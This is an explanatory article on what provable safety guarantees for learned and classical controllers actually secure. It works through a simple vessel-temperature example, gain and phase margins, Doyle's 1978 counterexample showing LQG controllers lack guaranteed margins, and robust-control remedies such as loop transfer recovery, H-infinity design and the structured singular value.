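# What provable safety guarantees for learning systems secure in practice

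## Models, margins and what a safety proof says

A provable safety guarantee is a theorem about how a machine will behave. It might prove that an aircraft under automatic control will not begin to oscillate, or that a robot arm will stay out of the space where people stand. Control engineers, who design autopilots, thermostats and industrial regulators, have long proved theorems of this kind. More recently, researchers have sought them for learning systems, in which a computer works out some or all of the machine's behaviour from data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, count 182 papers on the subject in one series of conference sessions since 2016.

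People demand safety proofs for machines that must almost never fail. Parrilo (2019) calculates in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* that, with 90,000 flights a day in the United States, a 99.9% success rate would mean 90 crashes a day. Even at that rate, a few hundred test flights would quite likely all succeed, so they could not rule out that crash rate. A theorem can cover every flight that meets its conditions, but most of the difficulty lies in those conditions.

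### One loop, worked through

Control engineers call the real system under control the *plant*. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on learned controllers, includes outside disturbances in the plant along with the hardware, so in a heated room the plant is the room, the heater and the draughts. The *policy* is the rule that turns measurements into actions, here the thermostat's rule for switching the heater on. "Policy" is the term used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error; control engineers usually say "controller". Once connected, the plant and policy form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. The *model* is the mathematical description of the plant that an engineer uses to design the policy or prove something about it.

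A very small example has most of the features that matter. Let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical vessel is off its target temperature, and let u be the heating or cooling that the policy applies. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t).

Without any control the error grows by 20% at each step, and an error of 1 degree becomes about 6 degrees after ten steps. The number b is the strength of the heater. The engineer believes that b = 1 and chooses the policy u = −1.2x. Substituting the policy into the plant gives

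x(t+1) = 1.2(1 − b)·x(t).

If b is 1, the error vanishes in one step, and no policy could do better. For any other b, each step multiplies the error by 1.2(1 − b). The loop is *stable* if errors stay bounded, but engineers usually want a stronger form of stability, in which errors also decay to zero. Here they do so exactly when |1.2(1 − b)| is below 1, which means b is between about 0.17 and 1.83.

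| True value of b | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of a 1-degree error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1.9 | −1.08 | 2.2 |

The heater is too weak to hold the temperature at b = 0.1, and so strong at b = 1.9 that each correction overshoots and leaves a larger error of the opposite sign.

The example contains two guarantees. The *nominal* guarantee is that the error is gone after one step if the plant equals the model (b = 1). The *robust* guarantee is that the error dies away for every plant in a stated range around the model, here any b between 0.17 and 1.83. The robust guarantee covers many more plants but guarantees less about each, since correction may take more than one step. Engineers call the range of plants the *uncertainty set*, and textbook treatments such as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's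 *Robust stability in SISO systems* assume that the actual plant belongs to it. In MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the actual plant equals the model times (1 + δ), where δ is the relative error. The vessel's policy tolerates any constant δ between −0.83 and 0.83, and that tolerance is its *margin*.

A larger margin usually reduces performance. With the gentler policy u = −0.7x, the loop is stable for b between about 0.29 and 3.14, so it tolerates a heater three times as strong as the engineer thinks. But on the model itself, this policy only halves the error at each step, while the original removed it entirely. If the heater never departs much from b = 1, the slower correction brought no benefit. Engineers call performance given up in this way *conservatism*.

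### Gain, lag and small errors

The margin in b is a *gain margin*, which is how far the amplification around the loop can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The other classical measure, the *phase margin*, concerns delay. Any real loop takes time to measure, compute and act, so it corrects an oscillating error late. Engineers express this delay as *phase lag*, in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle of the oscillation. At 180° the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction. According to Machine Design, a trade magazine, that reversal is harmless if the loop passes on only 10% of the signal, because the disturbance fades as it goes round. Oscillation sustains itself when the signal comes back reversed and undiminished. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before it reaches that point. In a worked example from the lecture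 notes *Stability margins*, the loop tolerates an elevenfold increase in gain, or about 45° of additional lag.

Delay can make the vessel's loop unstable even when b is exactly 1. If the policy receives each measurement one step late, so that u(t) = −1.2x(t−1), an error that starts at 1 degree swings through successive peaks of about 1.2, −1.7, 2.3 and −3.0, and keeps growing. The delay is an example of *unmodelled dynamics*, behaviour of the plant that the model omits, and measuring b more carefully would not have revealed it.

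Feedback makes such errors dangerous because the result of each misjudged correction becomes the input to the next. When the heater's strength b is 1.82, each step multiplies the vessel's error by −0.98 and the error slowly dies away, but at b = 1.85 the multiplier is −1.02 and the error grows without limit. A difference of less than 2% in the heater's strength is therefore enough to make the loop unstable. How much a small model error matters depends on how close the design already is to instability, and Doyle showed in 1978 that a controller that is optimal for its model can be almost unstable.

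Engineers responded by requiring spare margin. According to Stein (2003), a longtime Honeywell engineer, the standard military requirement for flight control is 45° of phase margin and 6 decibels (a factor of two) of gain margin. The vessel's policy, with an upward gain margin of 1.83, would fall just short of the gain requirement. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the specification's reasons for requiring margin: errors in the mathematical model, changes in the weather, manufacturing tolerances, wear, and calibration mistakes by maintenance crews.

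The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was violently unstable without its computers. Stein used the speed of that instability and the limits of the hardware to calculate that the best phase margin any controller could achieve was about 35°, which was below the standard. The aircraft flew under a special exemption, and its test flights succeeded for several years. A thin margin leaves less room for error, but many flights can still succeed if the errors happen to be small.

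A large margin covers only the kind of error it measures. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a plant with two loops whose stability plot suggests unlimited tolerance of extra gain and a phase margin of 106°. But if one loop feeds strongly enough into the other, a slight change to the plant makes the whole system unstable, and tests that vary one loop at a time miss the problem. The military specification called for such tests, even though a change in an aircraft's speed or altitude alters all its loops together.

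### The form of a safety theorem

A theorem about safety has the form of a conditional: if the plant, the algorithm and the noise satisfy certain conditions, then a certain property holds. The vessel supplies a complete one. Suppose that

- b is constant and lies between 0.2 and 1.8;
- the computer applies u = −1.2x at every step, without delay;
- outside disturbances never shift the temperature by more than 0.1 degrees in a step;
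- the error starts within 2.5 degrees of zero.

Then the error never exceeds 2.5 degrees, because under the first two conditions each step shrinks the error to at most 0.96 of its size, and 0.96 × 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.5.

Theorems about learned controllers have the same form but use harder mathematics. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a procedure that modifies a learned controller until a computer can certify it. When the procedure succeeds, no path of the closed loop from a stated set of starting conditions enters a stated forbidden set, either for a fixed number of steps or for all time. If it cannot establish this, it returns "unknown". As with the vessel, the starting set is a premise, so the theorem does not cover a machine switched on outside it.

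Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An *abstract guarantee* is a fact about a model that can be proved by mathematics alone. An *operational guarantee* is a claim about a physical system in its surroundings, and it follows from an abstract guarantee if the assumptions are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control and verification. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though safety was the most common guarantee and usually depends on what the machine can see. Authors also rarely stated conditions on the neural networks in their systems. Li and colleagues caution that page limits and habits of academic writing may explain some of these omissions, but an engineer who wants to apply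 one of the theorems still cannot check assumptions that were left unstated.

### Convergence, stability and safety

Researchers prove at least three different properties of learning systems, and these are easily confused. A convergence proof shows that a learning algorithm reaches an optimum, the best policy by some measure. A stability proof shows that the signals in the feedback loop stay bounded. A safety proof shows that the system never enters a forbidden set of states, or enters it only rarely.

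Suppose an algorithm trains on a simulated vessel with b = 1 and learns to minimise the next error. It converges to u = −1.2x, and a proof of that convergence would be correct, but the policy is unstable on a real vessel with b = 1.9. The algorithm may also try bad policies before it converges. For example, u = −3x multiplies the error by −1.8 at every step, and a theorem about the final policy does not cover damage done during learning. Conversely, u = −0.7x is stable on the model, but an algorithm with this aim should never settle on it.

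Likewise, neither stability nor safety implies the other. Suppose the forbidden set is every temperature more than 4 degrees below target. With b = 1.8, the original loop is stable, but a temperature that starts 5 degrees above target drops to 4.8 degrees below it on the next step, inside the forbidden set, before the error dies away. With b = 0.1 and a start at 1 degree above target, the loop is unstable because the error grows forever, but it is safe by this definition because the temperature never enters the forbidden set.

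Schoellig and colleagues stress that a system that obeys its constraints now may already be unable to obey them later. For example, a car heading for a wall at motorway speed from one metre away has not hit it yet but can no longer stop in time. To prove safety, researchers therefore look for an *invariant set*, a region that the closed-loop system never leaves once it is inside, and show that the region contains no forbidden state. The range within 2.5 degrees of zero was such a set for the vessel.

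A guarantee that violations will be rare is weaker than a guarantee that there will be none. One common formulation in reinforcement learning limits the expected total penalty for violations, so an occasional run can go very badly while the average stays under the limit. Many learned policies have none of these guarantees. In their table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues enter "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy directly from trial and error without a model of the system being controlled.

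### Four ways for a proof to miss the machine

A correct proof can fail to apply to a real machine for four reasons.

*Model mismatch* is any difference between the plant and the model. A driver who judges stopping distances from dry roads and then meets ice has this problem. Limits on force and speed often cause it. If the vessel's heating and cooling cannot exceed 1 unit, an error above 5 degrees grows despite full cooling, even with b = 1. The theorem assumes unlimited cooling, so it has no such boundary. Stein relates press reports that a Saab Gripen prototype crashed in 1989 because its control laws became unstable when the wing and tail surfaces could not move as fast as the computer commanded. The official inquiry had not finished when he spoke. Sensor errors can also cause mismatch. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models,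 points out that formal safety conditions lose their basis when the robot's estimate of its own situation is wrong.

*Algorithm mismatch* is a difference between the algorithm in the theorem and the one that engineers run. For example, a convergence proof may assume unlimited data and ever smaller adjustments, while the actual program makes adjustments of a fixed size and stops when the budget runs out. Engineers then can't rely on the proof to show that their program converges.

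*Specification mismatch* is a difference between the property proved and the safety people want. A smoke alarm can detect smoke flawlessly yet give no warning of carbon monoxide. The vessel with b = 0.1 is another example, since its owner presumably wants to avoid overheating as well as cold.

*Implementation mismatch* is a difference between the mathematical object in the proof and the code and hardware that implement it. Rounding errors, software bugs and late computations can make a controller behave differently from the one in the proof, even when the proof is correct. If a slow processor had caused the vessel's one-step delay, the growing oscillation would be an example of implementation mismatch.

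When a premise turns out to be false, the theorem remains true, because it never covered that case, but it no longer supports the conclusion about the machine. This does not mean the machine will fail. The nominal guarantee assumes b = 1, so its premise is false at both b = 1.5 and b = 1.9, yet the first vessel settles down and the second does not. To tell them apart, an engineer needs either a theorem with a wider premise or a test on the vessel itself.

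Some premises are also easier to check than others. An engineer can estimate b in an afternoon by running the heater and reading a thermometer. It is harder to check that no disturbance will ever exceed 0.1 degrees, because a year of records shows only that none did that year. Assessing any guarantee therefore means finding out exactly what was proved, which premises the proof needed, how someone could check those premises on the real system, and what happened when one of them failed.

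## Optimal control without margins: Doyle's 1978 counterexample

The vessel's policy was optimal for its model and still had a wide margin. By the 1970s control theorists could calculate optimal policies for much larger plants, and they had proved that for one important class of plants every optimal policy has a wide margin. That proof assumes that sensors measure the plant's full state. John Doyle, an engineer at Honeywell, showed in a two-page note that without this assumption an optimal policy can have almost no margin.

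### The linear quadratic regulator

The *state* of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs, fixes its future. For a cart on a track these are position and speed. A linear model describes how the state x changes under an input u:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B how strongly the input acts on it. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the policy that minimises the total, over all future time, of the quadratic cost

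xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

The designer chooses the weights Q and R. A large Q makes deviations expensive and leads to forceful corrections, while a large R makes effort expensive and leads to gentle ones. The optimal policy is linear, u = −Kx, with the gain K = R⁻¹BᵀS. The matrix S comes from the *Riccati equation*,

AᵀS + SA − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0.

With a single state, the margin follows from simple algebra. Suppose dx/dt = ax + u, where a is positive, so errors grow if uncontrolled, and the cost is qx² + u². The Riccati equation becomes 2aS − S² + q = 0, and the optimal control is u = −Kx, with K = S = a + √(a² + q). Now let the true actuator be m times as strong as the model's. The closed loop becomes dx/dt = (a − mK)x, so errors decay if m is above a/K. Since K always exceeds 2a, any m of at least one half is safe, however large.

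The same holds for any number of states. An LQR loop stays stable for every gain from half the nominal value upwards, and its phase margin is at least 60°. To see why, imagine cutting the loop at the plant's input and injecting an oscillation of frequency ω. The response that comes round is a complex number L(jω), whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the phase shift. The critical value is L = −1, where the signal returns reversed and undiminished. For the one-state plant, the distance from that point satisfies

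|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + q/(ω² + a²),

which is never less than 1. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* give the general version, in which the right-hand side is again 1 plus a term that cannot be negative, because the cost weights are not negative. This is the *return-difference inequality*, |1 + L| ≥ 1, which Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit to Rudolf Kalman.

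The curve that L traces over all frequencies therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around the critical point, −1. Multiplying the gain by m has the same effect as moving the critical point to −1/m. For every m above one half, the new point lies between −2 and 0, which is inside the circle. The loop can lose stability only if the curve crosses the critical point, so the loop remains stable. Likewise, an extra phase lag φ moves the critical point by 2 sin(φ/2), which stays below 1 until φ reaches 60°.

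Plants with several inputs needed further work because errors can affect all the inputs together. According to *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), P. K. Wong proved in a 1975 master's thesis that the gain result holds under simultaneous changes in every input. Safonov and Michael Athans then extended the 60° phase result in the same way, in work published in 1976 and 1977.

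This is a robust guarantee with the same uncertainty set for every plant, so a designer can rely on it without checking each case. MIT's lecture notes describe that set as all relative errors δ whose real part is at least −0.5, provided the weights are positive and the cost contains no products of x and u. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a study of controllers that suppress a rolling oscillation in aircraft, still uses the guarantee to establish input margins at every design point.

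The guarantee applies to policies that act continuously, but the vessel's policy acts in steps. That policy is optimal when effort carries no penalty, yet it fails once the heater is 1.83 times as strong as modelled. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state plant with stepwise control on which the LQR's tolerance of extra gain shrinks towards zero as the penalty on effort does. So even with complete measurements, no fixed margin covers every stepwise policy.

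### Adding the Kalman filter

LQR needs the whole state at every moment, and few machines have sensors for all of it. In one MIT teaching experiment, which levitates an object with a magnet, sensors measure two of the three state variables. In another, with a propeller on an arm, they measure only the angle. All these measurements are noisy.

The standard remedy is a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. If the sensors supply y = Cx plus noise, the filter updates its estimate by

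dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + G(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms repeat the model. The third corrects the estimate in proportion to the gap between the measurement y and its expected value, Cx̂. The gain G comes from a second Riccati equation, in which the strengths of the disturbances and the sensor noise replace the cost weights. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), this estimate has the smallest possible mean squared error.

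*Linear quadratic Gaussian* control (LQG) joins the two designs by applying the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −Kx̂. By the *separation principle*, an engineer can calculate K as if the sensors measured everything, calculate G without regard to the cost, and still obtain the policy with the lowest expected cost. The two designs do not interfere because the plant and the filter contain the same term Bu. When one subtracts the filter's equation from the plant's, this term cancels, and the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

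de/dt = (A − GC)e + noise.

The policy's actions cannot make the estimate worse, because their effect cancels out of the estimation error. This cancellation requires the filter's B matrix to equal the plant's.

Early applications of LQG control were disappointing. Safonov and Fan describe a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave poor results and recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. Safonov and Fan blame neglect of stability margins in both cases, but they wrote two decades later and give no margins for either controller. H. H. Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had already objected in 1971 that LQG theory did not ensure an adequate margin when loop gains changed.

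### Doyle's two-state example

With LQR's margins established, the open question was whether any part of them survived the addition of a filter. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered it with an abstract of three words: "There are none." His plant has two states, one input and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v.

The disturbance w has strength σ and the sensor noise v has strength 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Both Riccati equations have exact solutions. The optimal policy is

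u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q),

and the filter adds the correction d(y − x̂₁) to both estimates, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the input acts on the plant with strength m instead of 1, while the filter still uses 1. Two states and two estimates then evolve together, and the loop is stable exactly when every root of a fourth-degree polynomial, the *characteristic polynomial*, has a negative real part. The true gain m appears in only two of its coefficients. If s is the polynomial's variable, the coefficient of s is

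d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df,

while the constant term, which no power of s multiplies, equals

1 + (1 − m)df.

Stability requires both to be positive. The constant term is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df), so the tolerance for extra gain shrinks as d and f grow.

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 10, and the two terms become 16 + 200(m − 1) and 1 + 100(1 − m). The second term is negative when m exceeds 1.01, so an input just over 1% stronger than the model's destabilises a loop that is optimal for the model.

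Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. At m = 0.925 the two terms equal 1 and 8.5, yet the loop is unstable. The full test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, puts the lower limit on m at about 0.93. The table shows the results of this test for several choices of weights and compares them with LQR on the same plant. With LQR, sensors measure both states and the loop is stable for every m above 2/f.

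| q and σ | f and d | Stable values of m with both states measured | Stable values of m with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | above 0.5 | 0.924 to 1.063 |
| 1 | 4.24 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 60 | 10 | above 0.2 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 9,996 | 102 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

As the weights rise, LQR tolerates larger gain errors, while LQG's tolerance for extra gain almost disappears. Just beyond LQG's upper gain limit, errors grow slowly. With q = σ = 60 and m = 1.02, they double about every 16 units of time, compared with 0.7 units for the plant without control, so a short test could easily miss the instability.

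### How a 1% error feeds itself

When m differs from 1, the term Bu no longer cancels, which leaves an extra term, (m − 1)u, in the second line of the equation for the estimation error. Each command therefore distorts the estimate on which later commands depend, creating a feedback path that does not exist in the model.

For a steady command u, the estimate of x₁ + x₂ settles with an error of d(m − 1)u. The policy multiplies this error by f, which produces a command of df(m − 1)u. When m = 1 + 1/(df), that command equals u, so it sustains itself. With f = d = 10 and m = 1.01, for example, a command of 1 shifts the estimate by 0.1, and the policy turns that 0.1 back into a command of 1.

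Nothing in the plant counteracts this. Apart from the disturbance, its first equation is dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, so x₁ + x₂ is zero whenever x₁ is steady. The policy corrects only this sum, which can be zero while x₁ and x₂ are each far from their targets.

Raising q to improve performance increases f, and raising σ to account for stronger disturbances increases d. Both changes strengthen the false feedback path. Doyle noted that engineers had often treated a lower penalty on control and a larger assumed disturbance as informal ways to make a design *less* sensitive to errors.

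Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain that extra noise does not protect against model error because noise enters the loop from outside, while a wrong gain changes the loop itself. They discretized Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and set q and σ to 1,000. The optimal controller tolerated gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase error of 0.07°, and assuming a still larger disturbance narrowed the margins. Reinforcement learning found a similarly fragile controller when they tested it on the same example.

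### What the example does and does not rule out

Doyle's conclusion is narrower than his abstract suggests. Unlike LQR, LQG has no stability margin that holds for every system, so designers must test the margins of each design, as classical engineers had always done, and many LQG controllers may pass. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG loop remains stable if its model error is below a bound calculated for that problem. This is consistent with Doyle's result, since the bound varies between problems and can be arbitrarily small.

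Later accounts often go further than Doyle's counterexample. Recht (2026), in the lecture notes *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" and writes that the policy becomes exceptionally fragile once it includes a state estimate. Doyle's example proves that this can happen, which is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it does not show how often.

Doyle's plant is unstable without control. He remarked that stable plants with arbitrarily small margins are also easy to construct, but he did not print any. Venkataraman and Seiler tested a simplified model of a flexible aircraft from work published in 1981, with one slow overall motion and one fast, lightly damped vibration. Its optimal LQG controller tolerated less than 1% gain error. Lee and colleagues also give a stable plant for which the performance lost to a small error in the input's strength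 grows without limit as the control penalty and the sensor noise shrink together.

Lee and colleagues went on to prove that, for a variant of Doyle's unstable plant, the gap between a learned controller's performance and the optimum grows steeply as the penalty and the noise fall. If both fall by a factor of 100, any learning algorithm needs about 1,000 times as many experiments to get equally close to the optimum. They concede that the example is contrived and has no immediate physical application.

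A recent case comes from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, which uses more than 300 controllers in each detector to hold its mirrors and lasers in place. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, calculated LQG controllers for one mirror-alignment loop from noise measurements at the Hanford site. Every one had a phase margin below 10°, although 30° is the usual minimum. Because the instrument's properties drift during operation, they judged these controllers unacceptable and added an explicit limit on the loop's sensitivity, using the H-infinity methods that engineers developed after Doyle's note. These results come from calculations on a fitted model, but the model describes a real plant rather than one designed as a counterexample.

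In a letter to Doyle, the process-control engineer Sigurd Skogestad questioned the example, observing that industry now uses LQG almost everywhere, inside *model predictive control*, which recalculates the best sequence of inputs at every step, yet few people mention poor margins. He wondered whether sensible weights avoid the problem. They cannot on Doyle's plant, where even the mildest weights allow only 6.25% of extra gain. Skogestad traced this to an unusual feature of the example, a single disturbance that affects both states at once. When he instead used a form of *loop transfer recovery*, assuming that a very large disturbance entered only alongside the input, the LQG loop tolerated gains from 0.47 to 167 and had a phase margin of 61°.

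He also tried a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which acts on the measured error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. With his usual tuning rule, it tolerated gain errors much better than Doyle's design with q = σ = 1, remaining stable for any gain above one third. Its phase margin was 46°, against 9° for Doyle's design. By Skogestad's figures, however, the PID loop becomes unstable with an extra delay of 0.08 time units, while the LQG loop can withstand 0.13. The PID controller reacts faster, so the same delay takes up more of its phase margin.

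Skogestad uses the counterexample when reviewers complain that his control schemes lack the stability proofs available for model predictive control. He replies that most of those proofs assume perfect measurement of every state. That assumption no longer holds once an estimator is added, and Doyle's example shows how little margin may then remain. But he does not regard LQG as a bad method. In *You are not fair with LQG!* he responds to Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University, who had objected to a textbook example in which LQG performed poorly. Lindberg redesigned the controller with a different cost function and a slightly faster estimator and obtained a good response, and Skogestad accepted the correction.

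Doyle's advice to test each design is also incomplete. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, distinguishes how close a loop is to instability from whether the errors it tolerates include those an engineer should expect. Mathematics can answer the first question exactly, but the second depends on the physics of the plant and the assumptions behind its model. Lehtomaki complains that modellers rarely state the range of conditions in which their models hold.

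## Robust control: writing the model error into the theorem

After Doyle's counterexample, engineers could still design an LQG controller first and check its margins afterwards. Over the next decade or so, control theorists found ways to design for model error from the start and to prove stability for a whole set of plants instead of one. According to Safonov and Fan, these theorists had little to build on, because by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods that relied on margins, and modern theory had no notation for model error.

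### Loop transfer recovery

One early repair kept the structure of LQG. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, gave a procedure that brings an LQG loop, including its margins, as close as the designer likes to the corresponding LQR loop. The designer first chooses an LQR policy, then calculates the Kalman filter as if a random disturbance entered the plant at the same point as the commands, and gradually strengthens this fictitious noise. The procedure is called loop transfer recovery, and Skogestad applied a form of it to Doyle's example.

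Unlike the disturbance in that example, noise that enters alongside the command affects the plant just as a command of the wrong strength would. A filter designed for such noise relies less on the model's prediction of a command's effect and more on the sensor.

Doyle's plant shows the effect. Take the mildest LQR policy, f = 4, and let ρ be the strength of the fictitious noise. The loop is then unstable once the true input strength m exceeds

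1 + β/(fg), where β = √(1 + ρ) and g = 2 + √(2 + 2β).

As ρ increases, β grows faster than g, so this upper limit rises without bound. The lower limit, which comes from the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, falls towards LQR's value of 0.5.

| Strength of fictitious noise, ρ | Stable values of m | Response to very fast sensor noise, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.924 to 1.063 | 1 |
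| 100 | 0.78 to 1.37 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 to 2.54 | 16 |
| 100 million | 0.51 to 18.4 | about 1,300 |

The resulting policy reacts far more strongly to sensor noise, and its filter is no longer optimal for the actual noise. The UC Berkeley lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery* state that the method is neither an optimal design nor a stochastic one, because the noise levels have become settings the designer adjusts. The notes' theorem also requires as many inputs as outputs and a plant without *unstable zeros*. An aircraft that sinks briefly when its elevator moves to make it climb has such a zero.

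Ursu and Toader (2026) still recommend the method, and argue that LQG's lack of guaranteed stability margins does not discredit a theory whose parameters are so adjustable. But loop transfer recovery restores only the margins that LQR has. The procedure gives engineers no way to specify the particular kind of model error they expect.

### The unknown block

Robust control represents model error explicitly. If the model is P, the true plant is written as P(1 + Δ), where Δ ("delta") is an unknown stable system. The engineer states only how large Δ can be at each frequency, perhaps 10% for slow signals and 200% for fast ones. A robust stability theorem then applies to every Δ within that bound, whether it changes a signal's strength, its timing or both.

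The main tool for proving such theorems is the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames and I. W. Sandberg developed in the 1960s for nonlinear systems. Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 control engineers still regarded it as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". Under the theorem, a loop of two stable blocks that feed each other is stable if the product of their largest amplifications is below 1. Each trip round the loop then shrinks a signal to at most a fraction r of its size, so the signal and all its echoes add up to at most 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) times the signal's original size.

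To apply the theorem, separate Δ from everything else. A command u enters Δ, which adds an unwanted signal v = Δu to the command. That signal passes through the plant and the policy and comes back as a new command, −Tv. If L is the response once round the loop, as before, then

T = L/(1 + L).

Engineers call T the *complementary sensitivity*. Δ and T now form a loop of two stable blocks, so the closed loop is stable if

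|Δ| × |T| < 1 at every frequency.

This condition is also necessary when the set contains every Δ up to the bound. If the product can reach 1 at some frequency, the set includes a Δ with the timing needed to sustain an oscillation at that frequency.

We can check this on the chemical vessel. Under the original policy, u = −1.2x, an unwanted input v becomes the temperature error at the next step, and the policy then outputs −1.2v. So T amplifies every signal by 1.2, and the loop remains stable for any Δ smaller than 1/1.2, or about 0.83. This is the same margin we found earlier for a constant error in the heater's strength, but it also covers errors that vary with frequency.

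With the gentler policy, u = −0.7x, the amplification depends on frequency. It is 1.4 for a steady signal and 0.47 for one that reverses at every step, so the gentler policy tolerates less error than the original in slow signals (0.71) and more in fast ones (2.1). A one-step delay barely affects slow commands but produces a Δ of size 2 when the command reverses at every step. At that frequency, the product |Δ| × |T| is 2.4 for the original policy, and the delay does make that policy unstable. For the gentler policy, the product is 0.93 and is smaller at every lower frequency, so the theorem guarantees that this policy remains stable despite the delay.

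### H-infinity design

If stability depends on the peak of |T|, a designer can look for the policy with the lowest peak. Zames (1981) set out this kind of problem in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*. The *H-infinity norm* of a stable system is its largest amplification across all frequencies and, when there are several signals, all combinations of them. *H-infinity control* minimises this norm for whichever response the designer cares about.

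The norm measures a worst case because no input signal can grow in size by more than this factor. LQG instead minimises an average over frequencies, weighted by a noise spectrum that the engineer must know. A tall, narrow peak in |T| may add little to the average, yet a small model error at that frequency can destabilise the loop. Zames observed that engineers often know only that a disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for example, the disturbance may be a narrow band of sound anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. He also preferred the worst case for a mathematical reason, which is that the largest amplification of two systems in series is at most the product of their separate largest amplifications, while the average measure has no such simple rule.

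In practice designers multiply each response by a *weight*, a function of frequency that is large where they expect large model errors or want good performance. *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (Zames and Francis, 1983) used weighted norms to measure both the effect of disturbances and the tolerance of plant errors. In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis made H-infinity controllers much easier to calculate by publishing solutions based on Riccati equations like those of LQG.

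If all frequencies are weighted equally, no fixed linear policy for the vessel can bring the peak of |T| below 1.2, the factor by which uncontrolled errors grow. The original policy is therefore already optimal in the H-infinity sense. No fixed linear policy can provide a guarantee against every relative error of up to 90%.

### Errors in several loops at once

In a plant with several inputs and outputs, Δ is a matrix, and the tolerance depends on which of its entries can differ from zero. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, gives an example with two channels, in which the response to steady signals is

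T = [[0.5, 250], [0, 0.5]].

The loop breaks down when the matrix I + TΔ has no inverse, which happens when its determinant is zero. Suppose first that both channels have the same gain error δ. The determinant is then (1 + 0.5δ)², which is zero only at δ = −2. The same limit follows from the *eigenvalues* of T, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Both are 0.5, so the smallest shared error that breaks the loop has size 1/0.5 = 2.

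If the error instead couples the channels, so that a small fraction ε of the first channel's signal leaks into the second, then Δ = [[0, 0], [ε, 0]] and the determinant is 1 + 250ε, which is zero at ε = −0.004. The matrix's largest *singular value*, the most it can stretch any vector, is about 250, and 1/250 = 0.004. The loop that tolerated a common gain error of size 2 fails with a coupling error 500 times smaller.

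The reason is the number 250, which means that a signal in the model's second channel has a huge effect on the first. Nothing travels back, so the channels don't form a loop until a leak from the first to the second provides a return path. A leak from the second channel to the first would leave the determinant at 1, however large it was. An engineer who tested each channel separately would find generous margins both times. Recht compares this to an espresso machine with separate controllers for temperature and pressure, which affect each other even though the owner tunes them one at a time.

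The largest singular value can also greatly understate the tolerance. If each channel has its own gain error but no leak is possible, the determinant is (1 + 0.5δ₁)(1 + 0.5δ₂), and the tolerance is again 2, which is 500 times what the largest singular value gives. In 1982 Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, written μ, to avoid this. The designer specifies which errors are physically possible, and μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest one that makes the loop unstable. Here μ is 0.5 for separate gain errors and about 250 for arbitrary ones.

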